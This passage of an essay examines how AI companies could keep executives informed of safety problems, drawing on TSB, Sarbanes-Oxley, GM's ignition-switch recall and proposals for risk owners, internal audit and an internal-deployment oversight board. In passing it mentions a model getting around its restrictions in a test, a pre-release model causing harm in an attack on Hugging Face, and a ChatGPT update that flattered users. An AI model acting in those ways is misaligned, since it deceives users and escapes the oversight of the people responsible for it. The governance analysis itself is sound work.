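The case most relevant to AI companies involved Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Abarca had relied on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that the bank examined them properly. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620. He had accepted the assurances too easily, but he had not hidden anything or ignored an obvious alarm. A chief executive might accept good test results for a model in the same way.

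A regulator's own review in 2020 found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firms were describing themselves to the body that supervises them. Penalties for individual managers have been rare, which could mean that the rules deter bad conduct or that cases are hard to prove. In 2025 the government proposed simplifying the regime because of the burden it imposes, particularly the time taken to approve appointments.

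The American version is narrower. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify its financial reports. They must also certify that they have set up controls to ensure important information reaches them, and have evaluated whether those controls work. An executive who signs this and later says he wasn't informed is admitting that the controls he vouched for failed. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison, or 20 if it is wilful.

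A chief executive who certifies false financial reports can still claim not to have known they were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

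Research on how executives responded is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, American companies relied less on accounting estimates to raise their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act also introduced several other reforms, so the study does not isolate the effect of the signature. But it suggests that some managers switched to methods that auditors were less likely to challenge. AI staff could respond similarly to a certification rule, for example by deciding on a doubtful release in conversation and leaving it out of the papers the chief executive has to sign.

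Critics of both regimes also worry that executives will collect paperwork to protect themselves, and that companies will make a junior person formally responsible without giving that person enough power. An AI model's behaviour depends on many people's work, so naming one person could be unfair if they had little control over the result. But a written record of who is responsible is useful even when nobody is punished. During Fidji Simo's leave from OpenAI, a dated statement of responsibilities would have shown whether she or Greg Brockman answered for a particular product. British firms also have to arrange a proper handover when a senior manager leaves.

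Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to Meta and Google's parent company, and Anthropic comes under it by selling shares to the public. But the law concerns what investors need to know, so a decision that harms users may fall outside it unless large sums are involved. California's SB 1047 was closer to a safety certificate, since it would have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and later signed the milder SB 53.

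## What arrangements would keep executives informed

American law mostly leaves AI companies to decide which matters must reach the chief executive. Banks, manufacturers and airlines have arrangements that could be copied, though nobody has yet shown how well they would work at an AI company. General Motors adopted several of them after a scandal, so its experience is some guide to what they can achieve.

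### General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars, mainly Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions, because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some GM engineers had known about the stalling for about ten years. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

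GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He reported that May, after interviews with more than 230 people, and found no evidence that Mary Barra, the new chief executive, had known of the defect until shortly before the recall. Critics objected that his law firm had long worked for GM. Still, much of what he found was embarrassing to the company:

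- Engineers treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, because they did not realise that the switch also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper had made the connection in 2007, and GM had his report in its files.
- The problem went from one committee to another, and Valukas could not find anyone who was responsible for deciding what to do.
- Staff lawyers could settle claims of up to $5 million without the general counsel's approval. They settled claims over fatal crashes, and he did not learn of the pattern.
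- Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want any.

Barra dismissed 15 people and appointed a head of vehicle safety with regular access to senior management. GM hired more investigators and started a programme called Speak Up for Safety. The general counsel began reviewing every claim over a death or serious injury before the company settled it, whatever the amount. GM issued more than 80 recalls that year, covering about 30 million vehicles. So many defects can't all have appeared in 2014. Congress and the regulator were pressing GM hard, but the reforms probably also brought out problems that were known lower in the company and hadn't reached senior management.

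GM sometimes resisted fixing a problem even after hearing about it. From 2016 it repeatedly asked the regulator to exempt about six million trucks with Takata airbag inflators from a recall, and it agreed to recall them only when the regulator refused in 2020.

### A named owner and a written record

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI propose a full risk management scheme for AI companies, in which each risk has an owner who is personally responsible for managing it. A risk register, open to all employees, lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan with deadlines. A company could keep similar records of individual decisions, naming the decision owner, the alternatives and anyone who objected.

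This arrangement would address the unclear responsibility in GM's committees and behind the "we" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's apologies. Before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, someone would have had to write down that the Model Behavior team objected and why the user data mattered more. Writing that takes perhaps an hour. The register takes more work, because it is useless unless somebody keeps it up to date.

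The best objection to keeping records is that people who sue the company can use them as evidence. Staff who know this may write blandly or decide things in conversation, as GM's employees did when they stopped taking notes. Directors can reduce the problem by telling the company's lawyers in writing that they want candid records, but they probably can't remove it.

### A list of matters that must go up

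Most boards reserve certain decisions for themselves, such as buying another company. An AI company could write a similar list for sensitive product decisions, and require its staff to tell the chief executive before anyone:

- hides something about the product from its users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5;
- launches a model over the objection of the people who tested it, as OpenAI did in April 2025;
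- loosens a rule about children, which is roughly what Meta's content standards did;
- skips a review that a release would normally get, as Murati says Altman proposed for GPT-4 Turbo;
- restarts a test in which a model got around its restrictions.

None of these depends on money or on how big the launch seems. GM's $5 million rule failed because its lawyers could settle a series of fatal cases one at a time without reaching the limit. OpenAI's board committee has a similar weakness, because it oversees only "major" releases.

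The list would take some of the chief executive's time. The more serious difficulty is that whoever decides what belongs on it may want the product to launch. A sensible rule would let any employee add a matter to the list, but let only someone outside the project remove it. Even so, staff can list only the problems they recognise. GM's engineers would not have reported a safety defect, because they thought the problem was an inconvenience.

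### A chief risk officer who does not decide

Campos and colleagues separate the senior managers who make risky decisions from a chief risk officer who runs the process, challenges those managers and helps inform the board. The chief risk officer owns no risks, because one who did would be checking their own decisions under the same deadlines as everyone else.

By that standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is not quite a chief risk officer, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. OpenAI's safety staff advise, but they report to the head of research, who wants to train and release models. Few of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored have a chief risk officer in any form. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the closest equivalent is a governance board that includes the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

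A chief risk officer needs a salary and staff, and each challenge the officer raises takes time. The officer is also easy to ignore. Lehman Brothers' chief risk officer questioned its growing risks, and the company moved her to a government relations job in 2007, the year before it collapsed. A rule that only the directors may dismiss or reassign the officer would help. Product managers might also start to see risk as someone else's job, which is a good reason to keep them responsible for each risk.

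### Internal audit

Directors outside management work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes to fix this with internal audit. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the company's risks. For example, an auditor might warn the directors that the company's method for measuring a risk is flawed.

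Auditors would sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents. One of their most useful jobs would be to check whether a company follows its frontier safety framework. A promised pause is expensive, so the people who judge whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are.

For a company setting up such a unit, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds of audit:

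| What auditors examine | Examples | Cost | Delay to releases | How fast the findings go out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Dangerous abilities, filters | High | High | Fast |
| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Release approvals, escalation, power to override | Low | Low | Slowly |

Auditing escalation is therefore the cheapest of the three, and it matters most for keeping a chief executive informed. The last column may be too optimistic for OpenAI, where the reporting lines for safety changed several times in 2026. Gomez and colleagues also report that companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. They favour a head of audit on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists, and would give auditors different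 levels of access to sensitive material.

Internal audit is slow. It might well have found in the spring of 2026 that nobody at OpenAI had clear authority to stop a test, but it probably would not have caught the June 27 alert in the eight days before the next one.

Schuett acknowledges that staff may find internal auditors annoying, that executives may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also thinks auditors might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

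### An oversight board for internal deployment

Release review comes too late to prevent harm that a model does before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack. The year before that attack, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, proposed a way to cover unreleased models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing oversight of a company's internal AI use between two groups. A team of employees would test each model before their colleagues could use it, apply restrictions and write a report. An independent board would then decide whether the company may use the model internally and, if so, write a policy on which staff and other AI systems may use it and for what. The board could also call for new tests, read records of how people use the model, and receive concerns from staff. The strict measures would apply only to models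 whose test results cross a preset threshold.

The proposal would have brought a decision about unreleased models to people who gain nothing from speed. But it covers access to a model more than tests of it, so it might not have covered OpenAI's hacking test unless the company defined internal use broadly. Running the board would also be a lot of work. Stix and colleagues suggest reviewing internal use daily, which a few outside experts could hardly do alongside other jobs. The experts would also have to see some of the company's most valuable secrets.

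The best objection to an outside board is that it is only as strong as its final authority, and others may be able to overrule or disband it. Stix and colleagues raise this in a footnote to their own paper, citing what happened to the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman as an example.

### Getting a concern past four managers

Managers at every level have reasons to pass on good news. Campos and colleagues warn that, as a result, senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs about risk.

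Small losses at each level of management add up. In August 2026, four managers stood between Altman and a tester working on cybersecurity risks at OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that each manager has a 90% chance of passing on a serious concern. The chance that it reaches Altman is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so roughly one serious concern in three would never reach him. With two managers in the chain, the chance would be 81%.

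A direct channel, such as a hotline to a director, would add a second route. If a message sent that way gets through 90% of the time, and staff use the channel for a share *u* of their serious concerns, the chance that a concern reaches the top by at least one route is 1 − (1 − 0.66) × (1 − 0.9*u*).

| How often staff use the direct channel | Chance that a serious concern reaches the top |
| --- | --- |
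| Never | 66% |
| One time in ten | 69% |
| Half the time | 81% |
| Every time | 97% |

The channel does little good if people are afraid to use it. The calculation also assumes that each manager decides independently, but four managers waiting for the same launch may all hold back for the same reason. That makes a second route more useful, provided its reader isn't waiting for the launch too. The calculation also leaves out concerns that reach the top in such a mild form that nobody acts on them.

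A working channel needs a reader outside the chain of command, a deadline for replying, and protection for the sender. Schuett suggests internal auditors could be the readers. They don't work for management, but they are inside the company, so an employee can show them sensitive material without leaking it. He notes that auditors do not usually do this job. It would also take time, since they would have to investigate complaints that turn out to be mistaken or malicious.

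The best objection is that companies already have such channels and employees still do not trust them. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by June 2024, when company insiders were calling for better protection for people who give warnings.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had earlier co-authored *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but it did not specify the information.

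The researchers gave their own account a week later, in an open letter and in posts on X:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He said he got no details and nothing in writing.
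- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, and it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

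Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information. They complained of rumours about a memo for the board that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three researchers only after "a thorough investigation", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

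In both accounts, the company's stated reason was the handling of information. They disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether that was the real reason. In Korbak's case, the claim of "clear policies" is hard to accept without seeing them, because according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. In Wang's case, a company may reasonably worry about someone reading an executive's email, though dismissing her for an accident she reported herself would be harsh. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its findings, but without those findings or the policies as they stood in September, outsiders can't tell whether it punished the three for speaking up.

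Neither side says that OpenAI dismissed anyone for using a hotline or writing to a director. But Balesni says he talked to board members, and a colleague thinking of doing the same can't tell why Balesni lost his job. That colleague may keep quiet even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him.

Staff could have drawn the same lesson from an earlier case at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on superalignment, said the personnel department officially warned him for sharing a security memo with the board. He also said that when OpenAI later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The main official reason, according to the same post, was that he had leaked information to outside researchers. This is Aschenbrenner's account, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial of it.

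Two rules would make such cases easier to judge. The company's confidentiality policy could name people, such as directors and internal auditors, whom employees may always send anything to. And someone outside management could review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect. The company could cut off the employee's access to its systems during the review, so if the employee really had leaked information, the delay would cost the company only a few days' pay.

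### A worked example: a restriction that users cannot see

Suppose a product team at an AI company wants its model to give weaker answers to certain risky requests without telling the user. The company has a chief risk officer, internal auditors and a list of matters that staff must escalate to executives, including hiding something from users. The times below are illustrative.

| When | Who acts | What goes into the record |
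| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | The product manager, as decision owner, writes one page | What the restriction does, whom it affects, why it has to be secret, and what a visible version would cost |
| Days 2–3 | The chief risk officer's staff and one researcher from another team try to find fault with it | Their objections, or a signed statement that they have none, and their own estimate of how many harmless requests it will catch |
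| Day 4 | The chief executive, the general counsel and the chair of the board's safety committee receive the page and the objections | When each received it, and the chief executive's reply, which must state in his or her own words what users will not be told |
| Day 5 | The decision owner decides, unless the chief risk officer or the general counsel vetoes the plan | The decision, any veto and the reasons |
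| Day 90 | The restriction ends unless the owner renews it, after auditors have checked a sample of affected requests | What the auditors found, and who renewed it |

The chief executive may override a veto, but only in writing, and the override goes to the whole safety committee the same day. The directors can then reverse the override.

The reply on day 4 matters most because it takes a minute to write and is much better evidence than a signature that the chief executive understood the page.

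Allowing five days would probably not have delayed the launch of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's staff had built prototypes of its invisible restriction beforehand. Amodei might still have approved the secrecy, for the same reasons the company later gave. But before the launch, the critic from another team might have asked the question about a visible classifier that Nathan Lambert asked afterward.

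### Overload, paperwork and delay

A chief executive can't read everything. Suppose staff raise 500 concerns of all kinds in a month, and four successive managers each pass on 90% of what reaches them. About 328 would reach the chief executive, or some 15 every working day. Managers are supposed to stop the trivial concerns and let the serious ones through. The volume is a reason to keep the list short and limit notices to one page, as is Vaughan's point about unread documents at NASA.

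Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Schuett worries that staff may follow a safety framework only superficially, and an auditor with a checklist could be just as superficial. One possible check is for the auditor, with the directors' permission, to have a tester raise a realistic but invented concern, and to time how long it takes to reach the chief executive. If it never arrives, the directors learn that the reporting channel failed, which they could not have learned from a policy document. Staff might resent the exercise, so the auditor should announce in advance that such tests happen.

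Approval rules can also delay repairs. A five-day wait would have been too long for OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025. An urgent fix can go ahead at once if the decision owner records it and sends the notices within a day. The notices are still needed because a repair may involve another sensitive decision, such as OpenAI's choice of a replacement for the flattering update.

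### A chief executive who does not want to know

All of these arrangements depend on a chief executive who wants to hear bad news. Some don't, because once warned, they have to act or answer for ignoring the warning. A chief executive determined to avoid bad news can appoint a friendly risk officer, understaff the auditors or persuade the directors to change the list.

The directors should therefore adopt the rules themselves and keep the power to change them. That works only where directors can resist the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

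A promise to someone outside the company is harder to drop. OpenAI's restructuring concessions are in written agreements with two attorneys general, according to Not For Private Gain, so Altman cannot cancel them on his own. GM's reforms had similar backing. In 2015 it settled a criminal case over the ignition switch by paying $900 million and accepting an independent monitor, who spent three years reviewing how it handled safety problems. An AI company could agree to something similar before a disaster, for example by promising a regulator that its head of internal audit will report any override of a safety veto. The company would lose some freedom to act quickly and privately, so a chief executive who expects to use that freedom is unlikely to agree voluntarily.
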